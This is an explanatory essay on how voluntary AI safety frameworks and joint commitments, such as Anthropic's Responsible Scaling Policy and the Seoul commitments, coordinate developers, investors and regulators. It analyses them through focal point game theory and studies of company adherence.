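# How voluntary AI safety commitments and frameworks coordinate developers, investors and regulators

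## What the commitments are and whom they address

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, have made public promises about the dangers of their products. Some of these promises are in a safety framework, a company's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Others are voluntary commitments, which carry no penalty of their own if broken and which several companies often make together to a government. Lawyers call both soft law, meaning norms that create expectations but that no court or agency enforces directly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management in the industry was still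 voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

Governments have used joint commitments to get companies to write frameworks. Companies then cite these frameworks as proof that they are honouring the commitments.

### How an if-then commitment is built

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. A company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of capability, called the capability threshold. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes this design as a way to handle risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could appear quickly. The design also allows people who disagree about how near the danger is to agree on what would count as a warning.

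Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest example. Version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, contains all the parts of such a framework. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers assume an attacker with money, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge at the start. They compare what that attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

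The matching safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They require Anthropic to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run elsewhere) against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The company expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security at this scale.

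If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought that withdrawal and deletion would rarely be necessary.

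A footnote contains an escape clause, which lets a company relax its commitment, usually if competitors do not match it. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that this would add little to the total risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

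The main text gave Anthropic a broader way to change its commitments. Its board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, as long as the company published the new version before it took effect. Version 2.2 was such an amendment. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, a change the company called minor (Anthropic, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It says it put the safeguards in place as a precaution where it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

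### From the White House to Seoul and back

The joint promises came before the frameworks. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight promises that appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would:

- have internal and external experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming);
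- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- guard unreleased weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.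 Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised in July to test their models but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release one. Anthropic addressed this gap for its own models on 19 September 2023, a week after the second White House round, with the first RSP. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

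Sixteen companies then agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced jointly at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the companies had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

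The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, five of which concern managing risk. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, specify what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. The strongest promise, in the fourth paragraph, is that in the extreme case a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

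The remaining three paragraphs cover accountability and openness. Companies promised to follow the rest of the text and to assign roles and resources to do so. They also promised to be open about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. In those cases, they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Finally, they promised to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in checking them.

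The Seoul text specifies the structure of a framework but leaves most of its content to the signatories. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The companies also reaffirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item. Companies such as Zhipu.ai and Mistral thus took on a list first drawn up in Washington for American companies.

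More organisations joined later, according to a 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). An index by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 01.AI, Minimax and Nvidia among them. Companies were slower to publish frameworks than to sign the commitments. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first RSP. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated snapshot from when xAI's framework was still a draft, lists 11 companies that had published a framework and seven signatories of the Seoul text that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

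On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a full rewrite that separates what the company will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled the latest joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on internal controls, audits and board oversight that is voluntary, like its predecessors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of them except xAI have now signed all three joint texts. Microsoft and Amazon signed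 the 2023 and 2024 texts but not this one, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the meeting.

### Four audiences

Rival developers can read a competitor's framework to learn at what point it intends to stop and what it is prepared to spend on safeguards before continuing. They can copy the thresholds, which saves them from inventing their own and makes the two companies easier to compare. They can also learn from the escape clause what the competitor could do if they were careless themselves. Anthropic hoped for the first of these effects and called it a "race to the top".

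A company's own staff can cite its written commitments. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature has a stronger case when pointing to a requirement the board has approved than when voicing a personal worry. Version 2.2 of the RSP also included an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches and a promise to protect them from retaliation.

Investors have a different interest, because a promise that might take a product off the market or halt the training of its successor is information about future revenue. An investor could ask before a funding round whether the safeguards for the next threshold are ready, or could treat a missed deadline as a sign of poor management. Anthropic's account of how it meant the RSP to work covers its own organisation, other AI companies and governments, but does not mention investors, so any use they make of the policy is probably a by-product.

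Governments can use a framework to draft legislation or to compare developers. Some companies have also promised to do more for governments than publish a framework. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than its baseline standard. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, welcomed the Seoul text in 2024 but told reporters that regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

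All of these uses require a public text. On 9 September 2026, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework that the federal government uses to review frontier models, which was produced under his 2 June executive order. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process. A confidential framework may still guide the officials and companies inside the process, but investors and rival companies' safety teams cannot cite thresholds they have never seen.

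### Kept promises and changed behaviour

A voluntary safety framework could coordinate rivals, staff, investors and governments even if the company that wrote it keeps only part of it. It would do so as a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Testing this idea requires separating three questions that debates about voluntary commitments tend to run together: whether the company kept its promise, whether the promise changed what the company did, and whether it changed what anyone else did.

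Adherence is the degree to which a company does what its framework or commitment says. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found a handful of lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk minimal. A more serious case predates Seoul. Four large developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, but Computer Weekly cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to do so.

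A company can keep a promise without changing anything it does. The White House signatories promised to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and a company that already sells its models to cancer researchers can keep that promise by carrying on as before. To judge whether a commitment changed a company's behaviour, outsiders need to know what the company would have done without it, and they rarely do. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content, to comply with ASL-3. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company that wrote the policy.

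A framework's influence on others does not always track how well its developer adheres to it. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, but by its own assessment, its thresholds mostly failed to create the wider consensus about risk it had hoped for. The company was unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Conversely, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, after Anthropic had disclosed lapses in following its own. This is only mild evidence that imperfect adherence does not reduce a framework's influence, because the lapses were trivial and most of the companies had their own Seoul promises to meet. Anthropic's rewrite of its whole policy in February 2026 is a harder test of that claim.

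## How an unenforceable statement can change behaviour

Whether a framework can still guide other people when its author breaks part of it depends on how those people form expectations about one another. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied such expectations by asking residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City on a given day if the two had arranged nothing in advance. Over half named Grand Central Station and almost everyone named noon, as McAdams and Nadler recount in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003). Noon is a focal point because it stands out and each person expects the other to notice that it does, even though it is no better a time to meet than eleven.

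The two people face a coordination problem. Each wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Such problems have several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If both go to Grand Central, neither has a reason to be anywhere else, but the same would be true of any other place where they both went.

A suggestion from an outsider can help people coordinate as well as a landmark can. Schelling imagined a department store that puts up signs directing separated shoppers to meet at the fountain on the first floor. The store cannot punish anyone who waits elsewhere, yet both shoppers have a reason to go to the fountain. A shopper who received the same suggestion in a private note would have to wonder whether her companion had received one too, and whether he knew about hers. A public sign removes these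 doubts by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows what the sign says, knows that the others know, and so on.

Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because it is free to send and binds nobody. Many experiments have found that cheap talk helps players coordinate when their interests coincide. Its benefit is less obvious when players disagree about which outcome is best, as rival companies usually do.

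### Law without penalties

Legal scholars have mostly argued that people obey the law because they fear punishment or regard the law as a legitimate authority. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, Richard McAdams (2000) proposed a third reason. When people have some shared interest in coordinating, a legal rule can guide them just by changing what each expects the others to do. If a new country with no driving customs announced that everyone should drive on the right, most drivers would comply to avoid a collision, even if the police never stopped anyone.

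The theory also has to work where interests conflict if it is to cover ordinary disputes. Schelling's example was a bystander who steps into a junction and directs traffic after the lights fail. Each driver would rather go first, but both would rather wait than crash. Suppose the bystander signals one driver to stop, and she knows the other driver can see the signal. She now expects the other car to come through, so stopping is her best choice, even though the bystander has no authority and cannot fine her.

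In McAdams's account, private people and institutions can also create focal points, so the theory might extend to a company's safety framework. McAdams and Nadler mention that governments have the advantages of wider publicity, perceived legitimacy and sometimes a reputation for correctly predicting what people will do. A document on a company's website usually has less of all three. Government backing probably gave the Seoul commitments more publicity than the companies could have won separately.

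McAdams says that law can also change behaviour by conveying information. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on one of his lectures, gives the example of a smoking ban, which might reveal that lawmakers now think smoke is more harmful than people had assumed. A capability threshold could likewise show rivals which dangers a well-informed company takes seriously. Rivals can still learn from the threshold even if the company later ignores it, although ignoring it casts doubt on how seriously the company took the danger.

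### Two developers and a costly safeguard

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to add a costly safeguard before launching a model. If both add it, each gets a payoff of 4. A developer that adds it alone gets 0, because it bears the cost and loses customers to its rival. A developer that skips it gets 3 whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

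Let p be one developer's estimate of the chance that the other will add the safeguard. Adding it then has an expected payoff of 4p, and skipping it has a payoff of 3, so the developer does better by adding it only if p is above 3/4. A developer that puts p at 0.6 expects 2.4 from adding the safeguard, so it skips it. If a public commitment raises the estimate to 0.8, the expected payoff rises to 3.2 and the developer adds the safeguard, even though it costs as much as before and nobody has threatened a penalty.

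A commitment can change behaviour even if everyone expects some companies to break it some of the time, because an estimate of 80% adherence already allows for one breach in five. But if expected adherence falls to 70%, the safeguard is worth only 2.8 and the developer skips it. Its rival sees this and lowers its own estimate, and both may end up skipping a safeguard they would have preferred to share.

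The limit depends on how much a developer loses by being the only careful one. If adding the safeguard alone had a payoff of 2 instead of 0, a developer should add it whenever p was above one half. Commitments can thus withstand worse adherence when a developer loses less by adding the safeguard alone. Which promises a company breaks also matters, because p is the chance that it will add this particular safeguard. A lapse such as Anthropic's late round of tests gives a rival little evidence about whether the company would delay a profitable launch.

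Common knowledge matters here for the same reason as in the department store. Making one developer more confident that the other will add the safeguard is not enough if the other doesn't know about it. The first developer knows that the second will add the safeguard only if it is at least 75% confident that the first will too. A private assurance leaves each developer guessing how confident the other is, whereas a published commitment gives both information that each knows the other has.

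### When expectations cannot help

Now suppose a company that skips the safeguard gets a payoff of 5 if its rival adds it, because customers move to the faster company, and 1 if both skip it, because a serious accident becomes more likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does.

| Game | Choice | Rival adds it | Rival skips it | Average payoff |
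|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination problem | Add | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Coordination problem | Skip | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Add | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Skip | 5 | 1 | 4p + 1 |

Skipping the safeguard yields exactly 1 more than adding it at every value of p, so even a developer certain that its rival will add the safeguard does better by skipping. Both would be better off if both added it, but a statement that only changes expectations cannot make them do so. McAdams likewise distinguishes coordination problems, which require the right expectations, from cooperation problems, which require different payoffs.

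The payoffs also affect whether a promise is believable. In the coordination problem above, a developer that plans to skip the safeguard gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by misleading its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 instead of 1 if it can persuade its rival to add the safeguard. Every developer would therefore make the promise, whatever it planned to do, and its rival would learn nothing from the promise. In an intermediate case, a developer that skipped the safeguard would get 3.5 if its rival added it and 2.5 if its rival didn't. Two developers that both added the safeguard would then have no reason to change course, but a developer that planned to skip it would still have a reason to lie.

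Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing, and the answer may vary between safeguards. Repeated interaction complicates the question, because each party can punish a defection today by defecting tomorrow, and this threat may sustain cooperation. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, point out that the parties then have a coordination problem, because there is usually more than one way to cooperate. People who live around a bay could prevent overfishing by limiting the number of licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. Until they settle on one of these, they cannot agree on who is cheating. Similarly, developers who would all accept some limit on dangerous models need to agree on what counts as crossing it, and they could adopt a published threshold as the definition.

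People's motives can also turn an apparent prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which groups of three could contribute to a shared fund. Keeping the money always paid more, even with a small deduction for anyone who kept it. Yet groups that voted for the deduction contributed three times as much as groups with no deduction or with the same deduction imposed from outside. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some participants wanted to contribute as long as others did, and learned from the vote that others would. The result is encouraging for rules that the parties choose themselves, but it depends on people caring about reciprocity, and companies that answer to shareholders may care less.

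### Experiments on focal points

Outside the laboratory, a law's focal effect is hard to separate from fear of punishment and respect for authority, so McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler began with an experiment that did not mention law. Their 2003 working paper, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2005, describes a Hawk/Dove game in which two players each chose to insist or yield. If one insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each got $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

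The researchers recruited 103 undergraduates, of whom eight acted as leaders and 95 played about nine rounds, each time against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions the players received no message. In others, a spinner pointed before each round to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In the remaining sessions, a leader wrote one of these outcomes on the blackboard. The researchers chose some leaders by lot and others by their scores in a quiz on a recent election. They told everyone that players were free to ignore the message.

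Without a message, 51% of players' choices matched what the message would have recommended, about what chance would produce. The figure was 65% with the spinner, 74% with a leader chosen by lot and 76% with a leader chosen by quiz. The quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader was too small to be reliable. A device that everyone could see was random therefore produced more than half of the total effect.

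This was a demanding test, because following the message always left one player with the worse side of the bargain. If both players choose at random with equal odds, each earns 50 cents on average. Following a shared signal raises the average to $1, but the player told to yield earns nothing if both obey. Players were less willing to follow a message when told to insist than when told to yield. Compared with the sessions without messages, however, a message raised compliance by a similar amount in both cases.

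The 2008 experiments reintroduced law and used a prisoner's dilemma as a control. In the first experiment, 361 people recruited online imagined a dispute with a stranger over a cat that each believed they owned. Both had to decide at the same time whether to insist or give in. If both insisted in the Hawk/Dove version, a third party would send the cat to a distant shelter, where it might die, which the researchers valued at a loss of $200 for each side. If both insisted in the prisoner's dilemma version, the cat would go to a responsible new owner, which was worth $50 to each. The other payoffs were the same in both versions: $400 for insisting when the other person gave in, nothing for giving in when the other person insisted, and $100 each if both gave in.

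Some participants learned that the law favoured the stranger, but that a lawsuit would cost too much for either side and the police and courts would take no action. The law could therefore affect their choice only through respect for it or through expectations about what the stranger would do. In the Hawk/Dove version, insisting gives a higher payoff only if the chance that the stranger gives in is above 40%, and a law favouring the stranger is a reason to think that chance is lower. In the prisoner's dilemma, insisting gives a higher payoff whatever the stranger does.

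In the second experiment, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract in which only the compensation for a breach remained unsettled. Both sides had to submit a final proposal at the same time, and they would have a contract only if the proposals matched. In the coordination version, each side preferred the other's term to having no contract, but in the prisoner's dilemma version, each preferred no contract. For some participants, the law supplied a default term that matched the other side's preference, though the parties could replace it.

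| Experiment and game | Insisted, no law | Insisted, law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat dispute, Hawk/Dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat dispute, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination game | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

Respect for the law should operate in both versions of each story, so McAdams and Nadler attribute the extra effect in the coordination version to the focal point. The extra effect was 15 percentage points in the cat dispute and 18 in the contract negotiation. The evidence for the first figure is weaker than it appears in the table. The law had a significant effect in the Hawk/Dove version and no significant effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but the difference between the two effects was not itself significant (p = 0.12), which McAdams and Nadler put down to a lack of statistical power. The difference was significant in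 the contract experiment, but that experiment had only 92 participants in four groups.

In the cat dispute, the 97 people who said they had chosen what they thought they deserved barely responded to the law. Most of them insisted even when this put the cat at risk. A developer convinced that it is the responsible one, and that the world is safer if it stays ahead, might be similarly unmoved by what a shared text leads others to expect.

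In the example of the two developers, both sides agree on the best outcome and only fear being alone in pursuing it. None of these games has that structure, but an unpublished experiment by Bohnet and Cooter, which McAdams and Nadler also describe, comes closer. Groups often failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone, because the choice that led to it was risky unless most others made it too. The researchers then announced a 10% chance of a "punishment" of 200 cents for the safer choice, and added 20 cents to its payoff so that its average value stayed the same. Significantly more people then made the risky choice. McAdams and Nadler caution that some participants may simply have disliked the gamble or tried to please the experimenters.

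Together, the experiments make it plausible that an unenforceable message can change behaviour when people need to coordinate. But their conditions were very different from those of a company deciding whether to delay a model. The stakes were imaginary or a few dollars, and participants saw a single clear message just before they chose. The message also came from a third party, whereas a safety framework comes from one of the companies involved, which has its own reasons for wanting others to believe it.

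### The people who react to a breach

So far, each breach has weakened a commitment by lowering what rivals expect of the company. A commitment can also coordinate the people who might respond when the company breaks it. The political scientist Barry Weingast applied this reasoning to governments in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997, online 2014). He treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens, and argues that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

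A citizen who resists an abuse alone will probably suffer for it, but if many resist together, they may force the government to back down. Citizens therefore need to know which abuses the others will resist. Their situations differ, and Weingast thinks these differences are hard to resolve without some central help. A written constitution can provide that help by setting limits on the government in advance. The limits don't have to be ideal, as long as citizens expect one another to act when the government violates them.

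The same reasoning applies to a developer. Imagine an investor and a large customer who both dislike something the developer has done. If both object, the developer gives way and each of them gains 2. If only one objects, that one loses 1 and achieves nothing. Staying silent leaves each at 0, so objecting is worthwhile if the chance that the other will join in is above one third. Without a public commitment, each may be alarmed and still doubt that the other is. If the developer had publicly promised never to do this, each could see that the other has the same grounds for complaint, and they would be more likely to act together.

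This can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where skipping the safeguard was better by 1 however much the developers trusted each other. Suppose the investor and the customer can together inflict a loss of 3 on a developer that breaks its word. If the chance that they do so is above one third, the expected loss is more than 1, and adding the safeguard becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The commitment still contains no penalty, but it makes it easier for the investor and the customer, who could already punish the developer, to do so at the same time.

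A broken promise can still matter, mainly because it can prompt others to act. A rival sees the breach as a sign that the company is unreliable, while an investor, employee or official who has been waiting for others to act can treat it as the moment to do so. If nobody responds, the commitment loses its force, because each observer learns to expect the others to stay silent next time too.

Questionnaire answers from the 2003 experiment fit this account. On a scale from 1 (extremely unfair) to 7 (extremely fair), players gave an average of 5.30 to opponents' choices that followed the message and 4.54 to choices that went against it, even though some players had seen a spinner produce the message. They especially disliked opponents who insisted when the message called for them to yield. Players had no way to punish opponents in the game, so the ratings cannot show whether they would have paid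 to do so.

Acting on a breach is harder when the potential objectors want different things. An investor who profits from an early launch has little reason to join a customer who thinks the launch was reckless. Objectors may also free-ride. If an investor would gain just as much by letting others object, staying silent may be the better choice however clear the breach, and the objectors then face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

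### Doubts about how often it works

In *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's 2015 book *The Expressive Powers of Law*, the law professor Mitu Gulati accepts the theory but asks how often the effect occurs in practice. He writes that most drivers in his hometown in India treat a stop sign as a suggestion at most. Someone who came to a full stop would probably cause an accident, because other drivers wouldn't expect it. The sign is public and its meaning is clear, but drivers don't use it to coordinate. Gulati wonders whether they distrust the state's judgement, doubt that anyone else will comply, or know that the police take bribes.

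In the earlier example's terms, p is too low for the sign to raise it above the threshold. A developer that halts at its own capability threshold when nobody else means to halt would be in the careful driver's position, although it would lose customers rather than crash. Gulati argues more broadly that the sources of compliance affect one another. People who consider a state illegitimate are unlikely to trust what it announces, so the focal effect may depend on the legitimacy and enforcement that the theory tries to separate it from.

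McAdams has conceded much of this. In his 2000 article he does not claim that law's expressive effect matters more than its sanctions, and he calls for empirical tests. In 2008 he and Nadler noted that an established custom can itself be a focal point and defeat a law meant to change it, which would explain the stop signs. He also accepts that some people do not want to coordinate. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, he said that the theory does not apply to smokers and non-smokers who enjoy a shouting match, and that sanctions or legitimacy must deal with them. These concessions make the claim more modest, but they do not answer Gulati's question about frequency.

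Gulati also warns that people may coordinate on something bad. If a government endorses an inferior technical standard and everyone adopts it because they expect everyone else to, the standard may be hard to replace. A capability threshold that one company chose early, with little evidence, could similarly become hard to change once rivals and regulators had copied it. Evidence that a framework influenced others therefore wouldn't show that it improved safety.

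Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, writes that earlier game-theoretic models of social norms seemed "to be able to explain too much". They could show that cooperation was consistent with rational self-interest, but were less able to show that self-interest required it. He admires McAdams's book for its attention to the theory's limits. The objection still applies to voluntary commitments, because anyone can invent payoffs that make a framework look decisive, as the example of the two developers does.

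The control groups in the 2008 experiments are a partial answer. McAdams and Nadler predicted that the law would have no focal effect in one case, and it had no significant effect there. Nobody has measured the payoffs that AI developers face, but observers could still check the theory's predictions. If the theory is right, rivals and investors will respond more to a public promise than to a private one, and more to a breach everyone can recognise than to an equally dangerous one that only experts can identify. If they respond equally in both comparisons, something other than a focal point explains their behaviour.

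### Vague wording and too many texts

McAdams and Nadler give three conditions for a law to become a focal point in a dispute that involves some coordination. The law must be clear enough that most people interpret it the same way, it must be public, and there must be no competing focal point. AI commitments are usually public, but they often fall short on the other two.

When wording is as vague as the Seoul text's "as appropriate", two observers may both conclude that a company has fallen short without being confident that the other agrees. In the example of the investor and the customer, each would object only if they thought there was more than a one-third chance that the other would too. If vague wording leads each to put that chance at 30%, both stay silent, even though both think the company broke its promise.

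Breaking a vague promise does less damage to a company's reputation, because rivals and critics cannot easily tell that the company has broken it. But a vague promise is also less useful from the start, because a rival that cannot tell what the company has promised has little reason to raise its estimate of p. Precise wording does not remove the problem entirely, as Anthropic found when it struggled to apply its own detailed weapons threshold.

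In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance of AI*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi worries about the growing number of AI principles and declarations. One survey had counted 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019, and governments have since issued declarations at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Floridi compares this to printing money. Each new declaration is reasonable for the body that issues it, but unless enforcement grows too, each one does less to change what people expect and do. People stop paying attention to announcements that all claim to be historic, and companies find that they can sign without changing much. Floridi thinks companies' responsible-scaling commitments could lose influence in the same way.

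His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure whether later texts had less influence than earlier ones. He also allows that a second declaration may strengthen the first. Under the focal point theory, the effect depends on whether the texts agree. The Seoul commitments probably made the White House list more prominent by adopting it. Twelve frameworks that each set a different threshold for the same danger would be worse, because an employee or official who wanted to object could not be sure which threshold others had in mind.

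Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that replaces them. To tell them apart, he looks for a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for identifiable parties, and some monitoring or reporting. He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for regulation, and he puts the Seoul ministers' statement in that category. The companies' Seoul commitments do somewhat better on his test because they gave named companies a specific task and a deadline.

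A single company can also weaken its own framework as a focal point by revising it too often. Anthropic's many revisions may have improved its policy, but anyone who wants to hold the company to a threshold must first check whether that threshold is still in the policy, and whether the people they hope will join them have read the same version.

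## How far companies have kept their commitments

In the example of the two developers, the outcome depended on p, one developer's estimate of the chance that the other would add a costly safeguard. The most obvious basis for such an estimate is a company's record of keeping earlier promises. Researchers and watchdog groups have tried to compile these records, mostly from what the companies publish about themselves.

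### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original wording. For the promise to do research on societal risks, for example, they asked separately whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They used only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024.

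Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, whereas two people guessing at random would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments. An investor and a rival company are unlikely to agree more often than the two researchers, who worked from the same documents.

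On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Those that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks, which inflated the average, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this promise, with 11 companies at zero, while its results section gives 23%. The averages differ because the paper lists the data-analysis company Palantir among the zeros, although the detailed scores give Palantir full marks. Counting those marks raises the average to 23% and leaves ten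 companies at zero.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without saying so. Companies have a reason to withhold details of weight security, since these could help a thief. But they can evidently disclose something, because at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators.

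A company's failure to disclose information is harder to excuse when it promised to publish it. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to disclose anything publicly. Companies scored an average of 64% on that promise. Only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for publishing safety evaluations, which the promise specifically mentions.

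A company could also score zero because the promise did not apply. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they arguably did not cover a July signatory's flagship if it was no stronger than GPT-4. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

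Positive scores need similar care, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

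The 53% score is a poor estimate of p. It counts describing a model's capabilities as much as restricting access to its weights. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but at most four got credit for restricting access to the weights.

Whether a company failed to act or only failed to disclose what it did matters a great deal for assigning blame, but less for coordination. A rival that cannot see whether a company guards its model weights has no more reason to raise its estimate of p than if the company had left them unguarded.

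### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because companies agreed to publish a document by a fixed date, the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days later. It found that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

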